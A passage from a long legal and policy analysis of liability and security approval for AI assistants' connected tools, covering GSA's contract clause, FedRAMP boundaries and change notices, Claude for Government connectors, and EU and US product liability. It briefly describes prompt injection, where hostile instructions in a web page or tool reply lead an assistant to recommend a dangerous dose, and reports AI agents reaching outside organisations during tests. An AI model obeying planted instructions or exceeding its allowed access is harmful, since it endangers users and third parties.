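GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, an agency's departure from its own regulation for a whole category of contracts. Koses (2026) explains the process in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, an earlier version of RGO-2026-01 from January. GSA's contracting staff may use the new text immediately and must use it from the effective date. The text stays in force until GSA rescinds it or incorporates it into the regulation. Formal rulemaking, with a full public comment period, is to follow. In October, Will reported that GSA had not yet announced dates for the rulemaking.

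Palantir had argued that GSA has no authority to make a government-wide rule and had urged it to withdraw the proposal. A deviation is formally narrower than such a rule because it applies to GSA's own contracting activities and procurements. But other agencies order through GSA's contracts, so the deviation may have much the same reach in practice. GSA planned to add the clause to its Schedule contracts in an update on 6 November.

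The clause does not automatically change existing contracts. Contracting officers may add it to them at their discretion, and GSA's rules then require appropriate consideration, meaning something of value in return. An agency that bought the fraud assistant in August may therefore still be using it on the old terms, while one that orders it under a new contract has a right to notice within 72 hours if the contractor materially violates the clause.

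## US federal security approval: which connected services are inside the boundary

Even with a contract in place, the disaster-grants agency cannot switch on its fraud assistant until an agency official accepts the security risk and signs an authorisation to operate, the government's permission to run an information system. GSA's clause covers the government's data as it passes from company to company, but this authorisation requires someone to define the system's boundary before anyone uses it.

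### What FedRAMP certifies and what the agency approves

GSA runs the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, so that agencies don't each have to examine the same cloud service from scratch. The vendor documents its service, and an assessor, usually an independent firm, checks it. FedRAMP then certifies the service, and agencies reuse the evidence.

Each agency still makes its own decision. In its guidance on certified services, FedRAMP tells agencies to authorise the information system in which they use a cloud service, never the service alone. The official who authorises the system accepts the risk of that use, including the data, the settings and "the integrations enabled".

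A language model can't get FedRAMP certification on its own. Anthropic tells its public-sector customers that FedRAMP covers cloud services, and that models are software components that run inside those services. The same Claude model can therefore run in both a certified product and an uncertified one, with different connectors in each.

GSA announced a new direction for FedRAMP in March 2025. The new type of certification, 20x, relies mainly on measured results, while the older type, Rev5, relies mainly on written plans. According to its change log, FedRAMP released a single set of rules for both on 24 June 2026 and announced the first full 20x certification at Class C, the second-highest of four classes, on 2 November. A notice of 1 December describes how FedRAMP will close out the remaining Rev5 certifications. The 2026 rules already bind vendors seeking a new 20x certification. Most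 vendors that already hold a certification may adopt the rules now and must do so during 2027.

### From a boundary to an assessment scope

The traditional term for the line is the authorisation boundary. NIST's glossary entry *system boundary* defines it as all the components of an information system that an official is to authorise, excluding separately authorised systems connected to that system. If the agency's old case-management software has its own authorisation, it stays outside the assistant's boundary however often the assistant reads and updates cases in it.

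The definition is less helpful for the commercial records service that checks applicants' addresses. No federal official has authorised that service separately, so the exclusion doesn't apply, but few people would call another company's database a component of the agency's system.

FedRAMP has replaced its former boundary approach with a test that deals with connected services more directly. Under FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026), a vendor must identify everything likely to handle federal customer data or to affect that data's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Together these resources make up the cloud service that FedRAMP certifies. FedRAMP (2026) defines "handle" to include any possible action taken with information, so a records service that receives a name and address for one second handles them. A service that never receives data can also meet the test. For example,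 the supplier of the assistant's software updates could change how the assistant protects case files.

Suppose the contractor builds the address lookup into the assistant. The vendor of a certified service must document four things about each third-party resource that meets the test. For the records service, they would be roughly as follows:

- **General use and configuration.** The assistant sends an applicant's name and address and receives a list of past addresses.
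- **The reason for using it.** Investigators need to know where an applicant lived at the time of the disaster, and the agency has no such records.
- **Measures that reduce the potential impact on federal data.** The contractor might send the address without the name.
- **Compensating controls.** The contractor might log every lookup and block unusually large numbers of them.

The records service is then only partly inside the boundary. FedRAMP defines a third-party resource as one that is "not entirely included" in the assessment scope, so the assessor doesn't examine the records company's servers the way it examines the contractor's. But the contractor has to disclose the connection and justify it. The service doesn't necessarily need its own certification. Since 2 November, the product pages in FedRAMP's public marketplace have listed each product's third-party resources, separated the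 certified ones from the uncertified, and noted how the product uses each. An agency can therefore see a vendor's uncertified suppliers before it buys.

FedRAMP's scope is narrower in one respect than GSA's contract clause. Federal customer data is what an agency supplies to the service, not metadata the vendor generates, such as usage records. The vendor has to include only metadata that meets the general test in the assessment. The contract may therefore protect a month of lookup records that reveals where the agency is investigating fraud more clearly than the certification does. FedRAMP warns vendors that their contracts may require them to protect more.

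### Tools that need no certification

The White House budget office excludes several categories of online service from FedRAMP, so those services don't need certification. They include search engines and widely available services that provide commercial information without collecting federal information. Two of the examples in FedRAMP's guidance on scope resemble the records service.

FedRAMP excludes from the programme an agency's use of an address-validation service that reports whether an address matches and then discards the data. It includes the use of an identity-verification service that collects and stores personal details for later review. The records service is more like the identity-verification service, because it returns more than a yes or no and its terms may let it keep queries for years. Yet FedRAMP also excludes the use of business intelligence services to investigate grant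 applicants, as long as the searches don't expose sensitive government activities, which a search for a named person in a fraud inquiry probably does.

The same reasoning applies to AI products. A public chatbot is outside the programme if staff enter only public or non-sensitive information. A coding assistant is outside if it works on public code, but inside if it has access to a restricted code repository. The agency decides, because the test depends on how it uses the service. Connecting a tool can change the answer. For example, a chatbot that was outside when it only answered general questions may be inside once it can search the agency's email.

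### Changes after certification

Vendors usually change their products soon after certification. FedRAMP uses NIST's definition of a significant change, which is a change likely to have a substantive effect on a system's security or privacy. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) divides these changes into four types, and the vendor must decide which type each change is.

| Type of change | Example | What the vendor must do |
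|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Regular software patches | Nothing beyond keeping a record of its evaluation |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing agency data to new services | Give notice within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Adding an AI capability that affects agency data in a new way, such as by integrating a new third-party service | Give notice at least 30 business days before starting and again at least 10 before; report within 5 after finishing and within 5 after checking the result |
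| Certification class change | A change likely to move the whole service from Class B to Class C | Obtain a new assessment |

The notices go to FedRAMP and to every agency that uses the service. The vendor normally needs no approval, even for a transformative change, although FedRAMP can require a vendor under a corrective action plan to get it. FedRAMP recommends that an outside assessor review a transformative change beforehand if the security decisions need human judgement. In an emergency the vendor can act first and send the notices later.

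In the AI examples, sending agency data to a new destination counts as a more serious change than switching to a new model. Replacing the language model could change every answer the fraud assistant gives, but if the data stays where it was, the contractor may report the change afterwards. Adding the records lookup would probably require six weeks' notice, because applicants' details would go to a new company. This ranking makes sense for a security programme but would make less sense for the EU AI Act, because the Act's test for a substantial modification also covers accuracy and human oversight.

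The contractor might argue that the lookup extends an existing search function, so it is only an adaptive change. FedRAMP can ask for the record of that decision, but the agency may not learn of the connection until after it goes live.

FedRAMP's *Significant Changes* describes the older Rev5 process, in which agency officials had to review and approve all but routine changes. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) explains that the move to notices is meant to lower the burden on agencies and give the government the latest capabilities without undue delay. AI vendors have a strong interest in this move. OpenAI (2026), which obtained a 20x Moderate certification in April, said it would use the notification process to keep adding features to its government products.

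### Connectors in Claude for Government

Claude for Government, which Anthropic sells to agencies and their contractors, is FedRAMP certified at the High level. Anthropic's *MCP connectors* says the approval covers the Model Context Protocol "as a feature", so Anthropic or a customer can add connectors without another FedRAMP audit of the product. In effect, the approval covers the protocol but not every service that might be connected through it. FedRAMP's rules may still require advance notice if Anthropic itself adds a connector that sends agency data to a new company, because a transformative change needs notice even when it doesn't need a new certification.

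The government version is more restricted than the commercial one in several ways. Its catalogue contains only connectors that Anthropic has approved for government use. According to Anthropic's *Security and data handling*, which covers the desktop application, employees cannot add their own connectors, and the application disables any local tool server that comes with a plug-in. The assistant must ask the user each time it uses the Microsoft 365 connector to send mail or change a calendar, and an administrator can't waive this requirement.

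Web search requires an administrator to acknowledge that queries will leave the boundary. By default, the user then sees and approves the exact text of each query. The search company has agreed not to retain the queries.

According to newer documentation from Anthropic, an administrator can still connect any tool server by entering its web address, and the agency doesn't need to ask Anthropic to allow it. An administrator at the disaster-grants agency could connect the records service this way in a few minutes.

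The data's route also matters. The *MCP connectors* page describes requests passing through Anthropic's connection software, inside the certified boundary, before they reach the outside service. The desktop application instead contacts the server directly from the employee's computer. FedRAMP generally excludes software that a vendor delivers for installation on an agency's machines, unless the vendor and agency share responsibility for operating it. If that exclusion covers the desktop application, an applicant's name could travel from the agency's laptop to the records company without passing through anything that FedRAMP certified. The reply, including any hostile instructions in it, would still enter the certified service as part of the model's input.

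Other vendors set different restrictions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* lists only offline web search, which uses pages OpenAI has already stored, so the results may be out of date. A customer's integrations and custom tool servers don't transfer from the commercial version. In Microsoft's Copilot Chat for government customers, web search is off until an administrator enables it.

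### When the agency adds the connection

If the agency connects the records service to a certified assistant, the vendor's certification does not change. The vendor remains responsible for the security of the certified service, for instructions on configuring it safely and for giving notice of its own changes. The agency must decide whether the records service needs a FedRAMP certification, which data the assistant may send it, and whether the new connection falls within the risk its official accepted. Anthropic divides responsibility the same way in its customer guidance, and says that whether an agency must update its authorisation depends on the data and the agency's internal process.

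This is a sensible division, because the vendor may not know that the connection exists. In the desktop version of Claude for Government, the full log of tool calls stays on the employee's computer, and Anthropic's server-side records don't include them. The agency can set up an export of some details of each call to its own monitoring system. If it doesn't, there may be no central monitoring of the connection.

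FedRAMP's rules are less exact about the agency's side than the vendor's. FedRAMP (2026) requires agencies to complete their own authorisation and review the vendor's configuration guide. It says only that they "should" consider third-party resources, meaning those the cloud service uses, not those the agency attaches. The deadlines for change notices apply to vendors, so they don't require an agency to send notice when it adds a connector. FedRAMP also cites a March 2026 report by the federal inspectors general that highlights many failures by agencies to meet their responsibilities for cloud services.

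Drawing the boundary in advance is still valuable. The vendor has to find out where its product sends data before selling it, and an official has to sign the agency's decision. If the records company later leaks applicants' addresses, investigators can check whether the contractor documented the connection, the agency added it, or somebody connected it without authority. The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system offers no comparable starting point. However, the boundary only concerns security, so a certified assistant can still accuse the wrong applicant because a secure, fully documented records service had an old address.

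The main weakness is that a connection can change after the official has signed. The agency may add a tool, or the supplier may alter one the agency has already reviewed. In Claude for Government, an administrator can switch each of a server's tools on or off, but employees decide for themselves whether to use any tool the administrator hasn't listed, and may be able to give it lasting approval. Suppose the records company offers only address lookups when the agency reviews its server, then a month later adds a tool that uploads whole case files for analysis. Employees could start using the new tool even though no official has considered it.

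Agencies can reduce this problem by enforcing the boundary in software as well as in paperwork. An authorisation could, for example, allow read-only connections to the agency's own systems but require a new decision before any personal data goes to an outside company. Claude for Government lets a top-level administrator lock the list of connectors so that lower-level administrators can't add to it. OpenAI says that once a customer sets a list of approved servers, its coding tool disables any server whose name and identity don't match an entry. Neither control stops an approved supplier from changing what its server does, so the agency also has to block new tools until somebody has reviewed them.

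## European product liability: the manufacturer's control

A connected tool can pass a security review and still cause injury. Suppose a company sells a medication assistant that tells people which medicines to take and when. The assistant runs on another firm's language model and looks up each dose in a drug-information service run by a third company. The service returns ten times the right dose of a heart medicine, the assistant repeats the figure, and a user ends up in hospital. Any fine under the AI Act would go to the state, so it would not compensate the user.

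EU product liability law imposes strict liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for the harm its defective product causes even if it took every reasonable care. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

### The new directive and national law

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and treats software as a product. The recitals in their *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the text shortly before publication, list AI systems as an example of software, whether the customer installs the software or uses it through the cloud. The provider of an AI system under the AI Act counts as a manufacturer.

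The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from the original 9 December. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but the directive treats a substantially modified product as new. A vendor that adds a powerful tool in 2027 to an assistant from 2025 may therefore bring the assistant under the new rules.

An EU directive does not bind private companies directly, so each of the 27 member states has to pass its own product liability law by 9 December 2026. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith from less than four months before the deadline, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

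Germany has since passed its law, which the Bundestag adopted in October and which applies from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Sweden planned to start late, on 1 January 2027, under a bill that a parliamentary committee backed in November (Sveriges riksdag, 2026, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*). Five days before the deadline, the Austrian government had not put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person may have to rely on the older national law for a time, although the courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

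### Components, related services and control

Article 4 defines a component as any item, "whether tangible or intangible", that is integrated into a product or inter-connected with it. Components include related services, such as the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. A related service is a digital service that the product needs to perform one or more of its functions.

The drug-information service fits this definition, because the assistant cannot look up a dose without it. Most tools would fit, since a tool usually gives an assistant a function it would otherwise lack. A precise boundary around the AI system therefore matters less under the directive than under the AI Act. The vendor's responsibility for a component depends on whether the connection was within the manufacturer's control.

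A connection is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer makes it, or if it authorises or consents to a third party making it. The same rule applies to supplying a component and to modifying the product. Control also includes the ability to supply software updates, which the vendor of a cloud-based assistant normally keeps for as long as it runs the service.

The part about updates seems best read as covering only the vendor's own product, with the vendor's consent to each tool treated as a separate question. A claimant might argue that the vendor's ability to update the assistant brings every connected tool within its control, but that reading would make the rules on consent almost pointless.

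Tools that return data raise another difficulty, because information is not a product under Recital 13. A publisher is therefore not strictly liable for a wrong dose in an e-book. Traffic data is also information, but its continuous supply still counts as a related service under the directive. The medication assistant depends on its data feed in much the same way, so its vendor should not escape liability for an unsafe product by arguing that the software worked perfectly and only a figure from somebody else's database was wrong.

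### Whether an open standard or a catalogue amounts to consent

The directive's articles do not define consent. According to Recital 18, a manufacturer has not consented merely because it made a connection technically possible, recommended certain brands or failed to prohibit a component. It does have control over a third-party component that it presents as part of its product.

Supporting an open standard such as the Model Context Protocol therefore doesn't mean that a vendor consents to every tool that uses it. The standard only makes connections technically possible. If a user finds a drug service on the web and enters its address as a custom connector, the vendor has not chosen the service and may not know that it exists. Providing a button for adding custom connectors probably doesn't amount to consent either.

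A vendor that builds the service into the assistant before sale clearly controls the connection. It may also have control if the user has to install the tool. Recital 50 gives the example of a television whose maker presents it as including a video app, although the user must download the app from another company's website. If the app is defective, the television maker and the app's maker are both liable. Similarly, a vendor that advertises its assistant as checking doses with a named drug service would probably be responsible for that connection even if the user had to switch it on.

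A catalogue of approved tools falls between these cases. The vendor could argue that it is only a list of recommended brands, which is not enough for consent. The injured user could reply that a vendor authorises the connection, in the ordinary sense, when it reviews a tool, admits it to the catalogue and lets users connect it with one click. The user's argument seems stronger where the vendor tested the tool with its own assistant and can remove it at any time. It is weaker for a tool that got only an automatic scan, such as the Community entries in Anthropic's directory.

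A notice that the outside developer is responsible for the tool may help show that the vendor did not present the tool as part of the product. But if the vendor authorised the connection, the notice cannot remove the vendor's liability, because under the directive a contract cannot exclude or limit liability towards an injured person.

Recital 18 is a poor fit for agents that find their own tools. If the medication assistant searches a catalogue and enables a drug service while it is running, the vendor's product has made the connection itself, so the vendor has done more than make a connection possible. A court could reasonably find that the vendor authorised the services in any catalogue it gave the agent. An agent that can use any service on the open web is harder to classify, because nobody approved a list. The vendor might still be liable for the agent's own behaviour, since under Recital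 32 a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes.

### Who pays under Article 8

A manufacturer is liable for damage caused by its defective product, including damage from a defective component connected to the product within the manufacturer's control. If the vendor built in the drug service, the hospitalised user can claim the full amount from the vendor without having to find out whether the model or the service caused the error.

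The maker of the defective component is also liable if the connection was within the manufacturer's control and the component made the product defective. That could be the drug company or the firm that trained the language model. Liability is joint and several, so the user can claim the whole amount from any of the liable companies, and the company that pays can then seek a share from the others under national law. A manufacturer that integrates a small company's software may agree in advance not to seek a share from that company, but the small company remains liable to the user.

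If the user connected the drug service by its address, the vendor is not liable for a defect in the service. Recital 36 allows a claim against the component maker where the component is itself a product. A claim over faulty software at the drug company would probably qualify, even if the customer only used the software online. A claim over a wrong figure in an otherwise sound database might not, because the company could argue that it supplied only information. The user might then have no strict liability claim against the drug company and would have to show that the assistant itself was defective.

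If the AI vendor is based outside the EU, as many are, the user can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. A distributor becomes liable if no responsible company in the EU can be identified and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the user's request. The same rule can apply to an online marketplace only if it makes an average consumer believe that the product comes from the marketplace itself or from a trader under its control.

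### When a customer becomes the manufacturer

Suppose a care home buys the medication assistant and connects it to a cabinet that releases pills whenever the assistant requests them. The vendor designed the assistant on the assumption that a nurse would read each reminder. Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then markets it or puts it into service, counts as a manufacturer of that product. The directive tests in two ways whether a modification is substantial:

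1. If EU or national safety rules for the product set a threshold, a modification is substantial when it meets that threshold.
2. If they set none, a modification is substantial when it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also change the nature of the hazard, create a new hazard or increase the level of risk.

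For a high-risk AI system, the first test leads to Article 3(23) of the AI Act, which treats an unplanned change as substantial if it affects compliance or alters the assessed purpose. If the medication assistant is high-risk, the pill cabinet very likely affects compliance because it removes the nurse's review. The care home would then become the provider under the AI Act and a manufacturer under product liability law. A resident who swallowed the wrong pills could claim compensation from the home without proving that anyone there was careless.

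Unlike the AI Act's test, the directive's second test and the Blue Guide's test require a changed, new or greater hazard. Connecting a tool that warns of dangerous drug combinations could therefore make the care home a manufacturer under the first test, but probably not under the second. Even if the care home were a manufacturer, an injured resident would still need to show a defect.

The care home also has a defence if it proves that the defect relates to a part of the product that its modification did not affect. Suppose the language model misread a prescription and the cabinet released the wrong pills. The care home could blame the model, which it did not modify. The vendor could reply that a nurse would have caught the mistake if the care home had not connected the cabinet. The wording of the defence does not settle how a court should treat an existing flaw that becomes dangerous only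 because of a new tool.

The AI Act's high-risk duties for AI in medical devices start only in August 2028. Before then, a vendor may not have done a conformity assessment under the Act that a court could compare the change with. The court might instead use the threshold in other safety law, such as the EU's general product safety regulation, or the directive's second test if no threshold applies.

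If the vendor authorised the connection to the cabinet, the modification took place within the vendor's control, so Article 8(2) does not make the care home a manufacturer. Without that authorisation, the care home may become liable, and the vendor can argue that the defect did not exist when it sold the assistant. A person who connects a pill dispenser at home for private use does not become a manufacturer, because putting a product into service means using it in the course of a commercial activity.

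### Defects that involve a tool nobody approved

A vendor that did not consent to a tool can still be liable for a defect in its own assistant. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. In assessing this, the court must consider the reasonably foreseeable effect on the product of other products that people can be expected to use with it, including those connected to it.

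The vendor of a medication assistant with an open connection can expect users to attach drug databases and some of those databases to contain errors. If the assistant passes on a dose ten times the normal maximum without any check, it may be defective whichever database supplied the figure. A warning in the manual to connect only reliable sources would not be enough, since warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. But the vendor would have a good defence if the wrong figure was plausible and no reasonable check could have caught it.

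The same reasoning applies when a tool stops working. The directive does not treat internet access as a related service, so the vendor is not liable for the failed connection itself. But a product that becomes unsafe when it loses its connection can be defective. For example, an assistant that can't reach the drug service should tell the user instead of guessing the dose.

An attack through a tool does not necessarily reduce the vendor's liability. If hostile instructions on a web page cause the assistant to recommend a dangerous dose, the attacker has contributed to the harm, but under Article 13 the vendor remains fully liable to the user if the assistant's vulnerability made it defective. A court may reduce the compensation if the user's negligence contributed to the harm, for example because they failed to install an update that would have prevented it.

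### Defences for tools that change after sale

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. This defence would have been very useful to AI vendors, because tool suppliers often alter their products. Article 11(2) removes the defence where the defect comes from software, a related service, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, provided that the cause is within the manufacturer's control.

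The vendor remains liable even if the built-in drug service worked correctly on the day of sale and its supplier introduced an error six months later. The vendor therefore has a strong reason to retest the connection and to require its suppliers to notify it of changes.

A component maker can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the instructions of that product's manufacturer. Suppose the drug service gives a dose in micrograms and the vendor's assistant displays the number as milligrams. The company that provides the drug service should not have to pay, because the vendor's software caused the error.

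Another defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available. The relevant period includes the time the product remains within the manufacturer's control, so a vendor that keeps updating its assistant has to keep up with research. It could hardly use this defence for prompt injection, which security researchers have already described. Countries can restrict the defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it altogether, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

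### Open-source connectors

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a connector for the drug service is therefore not liable for mistakes in the code. If the vendor builds that connector into its assistant, the vendor is liable for the connector's defects under Recital 15. If a user adds the connector without the vendor's consent, perhaps nobody is strictly liable for the connector itself.

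This exclusion does not cover open-source software that is supplied commercially. If the drug company publishes an open-source connector to sell subscriptions to its database, a court could find that it supplied the code commercially. The directive also treats software as commercial if the supplier exchanges it for personal data and uses the data for anything beyond improving security, compatibility or interoperability. The exemption for tool suppliers in Article 25(4) of the AI Act depends instead on the licence and public availability, so the drug company might have no duty to help a provider with its paperwork but still have to compensate someone its connector injured.

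### Proving what went wrong

The hospitalised user may not know whether the wrong dose came from the language model, the connector or the drug database. Once the user presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, such as the record of the tool call. If the vendor does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

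The court also presumes a defect if the user shows an obvious malfunction in normal use or a breach of mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. Failing to build in legally required logging can count as such a breach. The vendor of a high-risk system that keeps no record of its actions could therefore be in a worse position in court, even if the missing records did not cause the injury.

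Article 10(4) adds a presumption for technically complex cases. If proof remains excessively difficult after disclosure, the user only needs to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. A user suing over an AI system does not have to explain how it works internally. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions. According to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", although the directive does not expressly allow countries to vary it.

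These rules help most when the tool was within the vendor's control, because the vendor is then liable for both the assistant and the tool. If the user added the tool, the source of the error matters much more. The user may need evidence from a small foreign supplier, while the vendor and the supplier blame each other.

### Which losses count

The directive covers only damage suffered by natural persons, so a company cannot claim for its own losses. It also limits the types of damage covered.

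| What happens | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A wrong dose puts a user in hospital | Yes, including lost income; national law decides on pain and suffering |
| A companion assistant causes a medically recognised psychological illness | Yes |
| A home-control tool floods a private flat | Yes |
| A file tool deletes the only copies of a family's photographs | Yes, for the resulting losses, such as the cost of recovery |
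| The same tool corrupts a care home's work records | No, because the data has a professional use |
| An agent sends money to the wrong account | No, because this is purely an economic loss |
| A recruitment assistant discriminates against an applicant | No, unless it also causes damage of a covered type |
| A connector leaks somebody's medical history | No, but data protection law may provide compensation |

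In each covered case, the claimant must still prove a defect and causation, with the help of any presumption that applies.

Many of the most likely mistakes by agents with office and payment tools therefore fall outside the directive. Under it, a vendor that sells an agent under its own brand would have to pay for a user's injury but not for a misdirected transfer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), an article in a French trade publication, contrasts this strict liability for injuries with JPMorgan's terms, which make customers bear the losses its AI agent causes.

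The directive still covers far more products than the AI Act's high-risk rules, because it is not limited to a list of uses. Januschewsky, who is about to test his first app meant for other users, considers the directive more important than the AI Act for small firms that build their own software. That is plausible for a firm whose product could injure someone or destroy private data, but less so for one that makes recruitment software.

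### The case for a control test

The control test puts the cost of a defective tool on a company that made a decision about connecting it. A vendor that builds in a drug service can compare suppliers, test the service, negotiate a contract and insure the remaining risk. The user can do none of this and sees only one product. The control test also leaves room for products that let users attach their own tools. If the vendor had to pay for every defect in those tools, it would have good reason to block them all, including useful ones from small suppliers.

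The directive's weak point is the meaning of consent. Its examples concern household appliances and televisions, whose manufacturers typically deal with only a few other companies. An AI vendor may list thousands of connectors, review some, rank others and let an agent choose among them. In such a catalogue, it is hard to tell whether the vendor is recommending a brand or presenting a component as part of the product. No court has ruled on this distinction yet, because the new rules do not apply until next week.

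The test could also discourage safety reviews, because a more careful vendor could end up with more liability. A vendor that examines each tool and approves only the good ones appears to have authorised them, while a vendor that lets users connect anything can say that it merely provided a technical possibility. Article 7 partly corrects this, because an assistant that accepts dangerous instructions from any source may itself be defective. But the injured person then has to prove a defect in the assistant, which can be harder than proving one in an obviously broken tool.

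Courts could reduce the problem by giving more weight to how the vendor presents a tool and how much power it has over the connection than to whether it reviewed the tool. A safety scan of a third-party tool would not by itself amount to consent if the vendor clearly described it as a safety scan. A vendor that puts the tool on its main screen, advertises the combined function and decides when the assistant uses it would find it hard to deny consent. This reading fits Recital 18, where the word "merely" suggests that a technical possibility can be enough when combined with other conduct. Vendors of large catalogues would still be uncertain about many individual tools.

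### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive and national fault law

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have made claims under national fault law easier to prove, including claims for some losses that product liability does not cover. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law and make the EU more competitive (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

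In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. The Act imposes safety duties and fines, but the fines do not compensate injured people. The charger comparison is also incomplete, because the new product liability directive already covers AI systems that physically injure consumers.

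The gap is clearer for harm during testing. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, tells Jahangir (2026) that several members of the European Parliament have pointed to gaps in the law in response to recent incidents in which AI agents reached external organisations during tests. A manufacturer has a defence under the product liability directive if it never put the product on the market or into service. Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so a company whose systems an agent broke into cannot. Van Sparrentak wants a new law to cover testing and development.

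For now, compensation for these losses depends mainly on contracts and national liability law, which the directive leaves in place. Someone whose agent paid the wrong person might sue the vendor for breach of contract, and a rejected job applicant might use discrimination law. Without a contract or a special statute, a claimant usually has to prove fault, for example that the vendor connected a payment tool without testing it or ignored reports of wrong transfers. The rules on proof differ between countries, and the directive's presumptions do not apply to losses it does not cover.

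## American product liability: component makers, integrators and altered products

If the medication assistant gives an American user ten times the right dose, who pays depends mostly on state law. The United States has no single product liability statute like the EU directive. Judges have developed most of the law case by case, so the same claim could succeed in one state and fail in another. Federal courts hear many of these cases, usually because the parties come from different states, but they still apply state law.

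The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of American product liability case law called Restatements. These aren't binding until a court adopts them, as courts often do. A company that sells a defective product is generally liable to people the product injures. The defect can be in how a single item was made, in the design, or in missing instructions or warnings. Claimants usually also sue for negligence, which requires proof of careless conduct but doesn't depend on whether the thing that injured them counts as a product.

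No American appeal court appears to have ruled on who is liable when a third-party tool connected to an AI system causes an injury. Judges would have to reason from older cases about moulding machines, meat grinders and ships' pumps, and from a few early decisions about chatbots.

### Whether an AI system is a product

Strict liability applies only to products, and the Restatements were written with physical goods in mind. Section 402A of the Second Restatement, from 1965, gives a car, a water heater and a chair as examples. The Third Restatement, from 1998, defines a product as tangible personal property and extends the term to other things, such as electricity, that people distribute and use in a similar way. Neither definition mentions software.

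The best-known ruling on an AI product is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Character.AI is an app whose chatbots imitate fictional characters and other people. Megan Garcia sued its maker, the maker's founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had used the app heavily, died by suicide. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case before anyone had presented evidence, so the judge had to assume Garcia's allegations were true.

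In *Garcia*, the defendants argued that the Character.AI app was a service. The judge found courts split on whether virtual platforms are products, but drew on *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Florida trial court decision. A Lyft driver had hit the claimant, who blamed the app for distracting the driver. The trial court treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app and not the ideas in it. In May 2025, the *Garcia* judge likewise treated Character.AI as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, but not so far as they arose from ideas or expressions within it.

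A similar distinction would apply to the medication assistant. Failing to compare a dose with the normal maximum is a design choice, while the wrong figure in the drug company's database is information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher strictly liable to two people who ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on its encyclopedia. But the court said aeronautical charts were different, since other courts had treated them as products because pilots use them much like an instrument. It suggested that software might also count as a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for. A service that software queries for a dose seems closer to a chart than to an encyclopedia because nobody consults it for its ideas, so the drug company can't count on a publisher's protection.

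*Garcia* ended without a trial. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The companies had agreed in principle to settle several such suits (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The court had treated the app as a product for some claims, so Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* slightly understates the ruling when it describes the product question as still open at settlement. But the ruling was a preliminary one by a single trial judge, and other courts are free to disagree.

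Courts have added little since then. In February 2026 the California Superior Court in San Francisco coordinated twelve suits over psychological harm and suicide that the claimants blame on ChatGPT, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The proceeding is called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), but the name doesn't mean the court has accepted ChatGPT as a product. In Florida, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT can't be a product, as Law360 reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

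Whether something legally counts as a product may matter less than it seems, because a claimant can also win by proving negligence. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. The court in that case, *K.G.M. v. Meta*, was unwilling to extend product liability to such features, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which argues for doing so. Similarly, a drug company whose service did not count as a "product" could still be liable for negligence, for example if it ignored reports of wrong doses.

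### Section 5 and the maker of a component

Section 5 of the Third Restatement covers a company that sells a component which somebody else builds into a finished product. The component seller is liable for harm in either of two situations:

1. The component is itself defective, and its defect causes the harm.
2. The seller substantially participates in integrating the component into the design of the product, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

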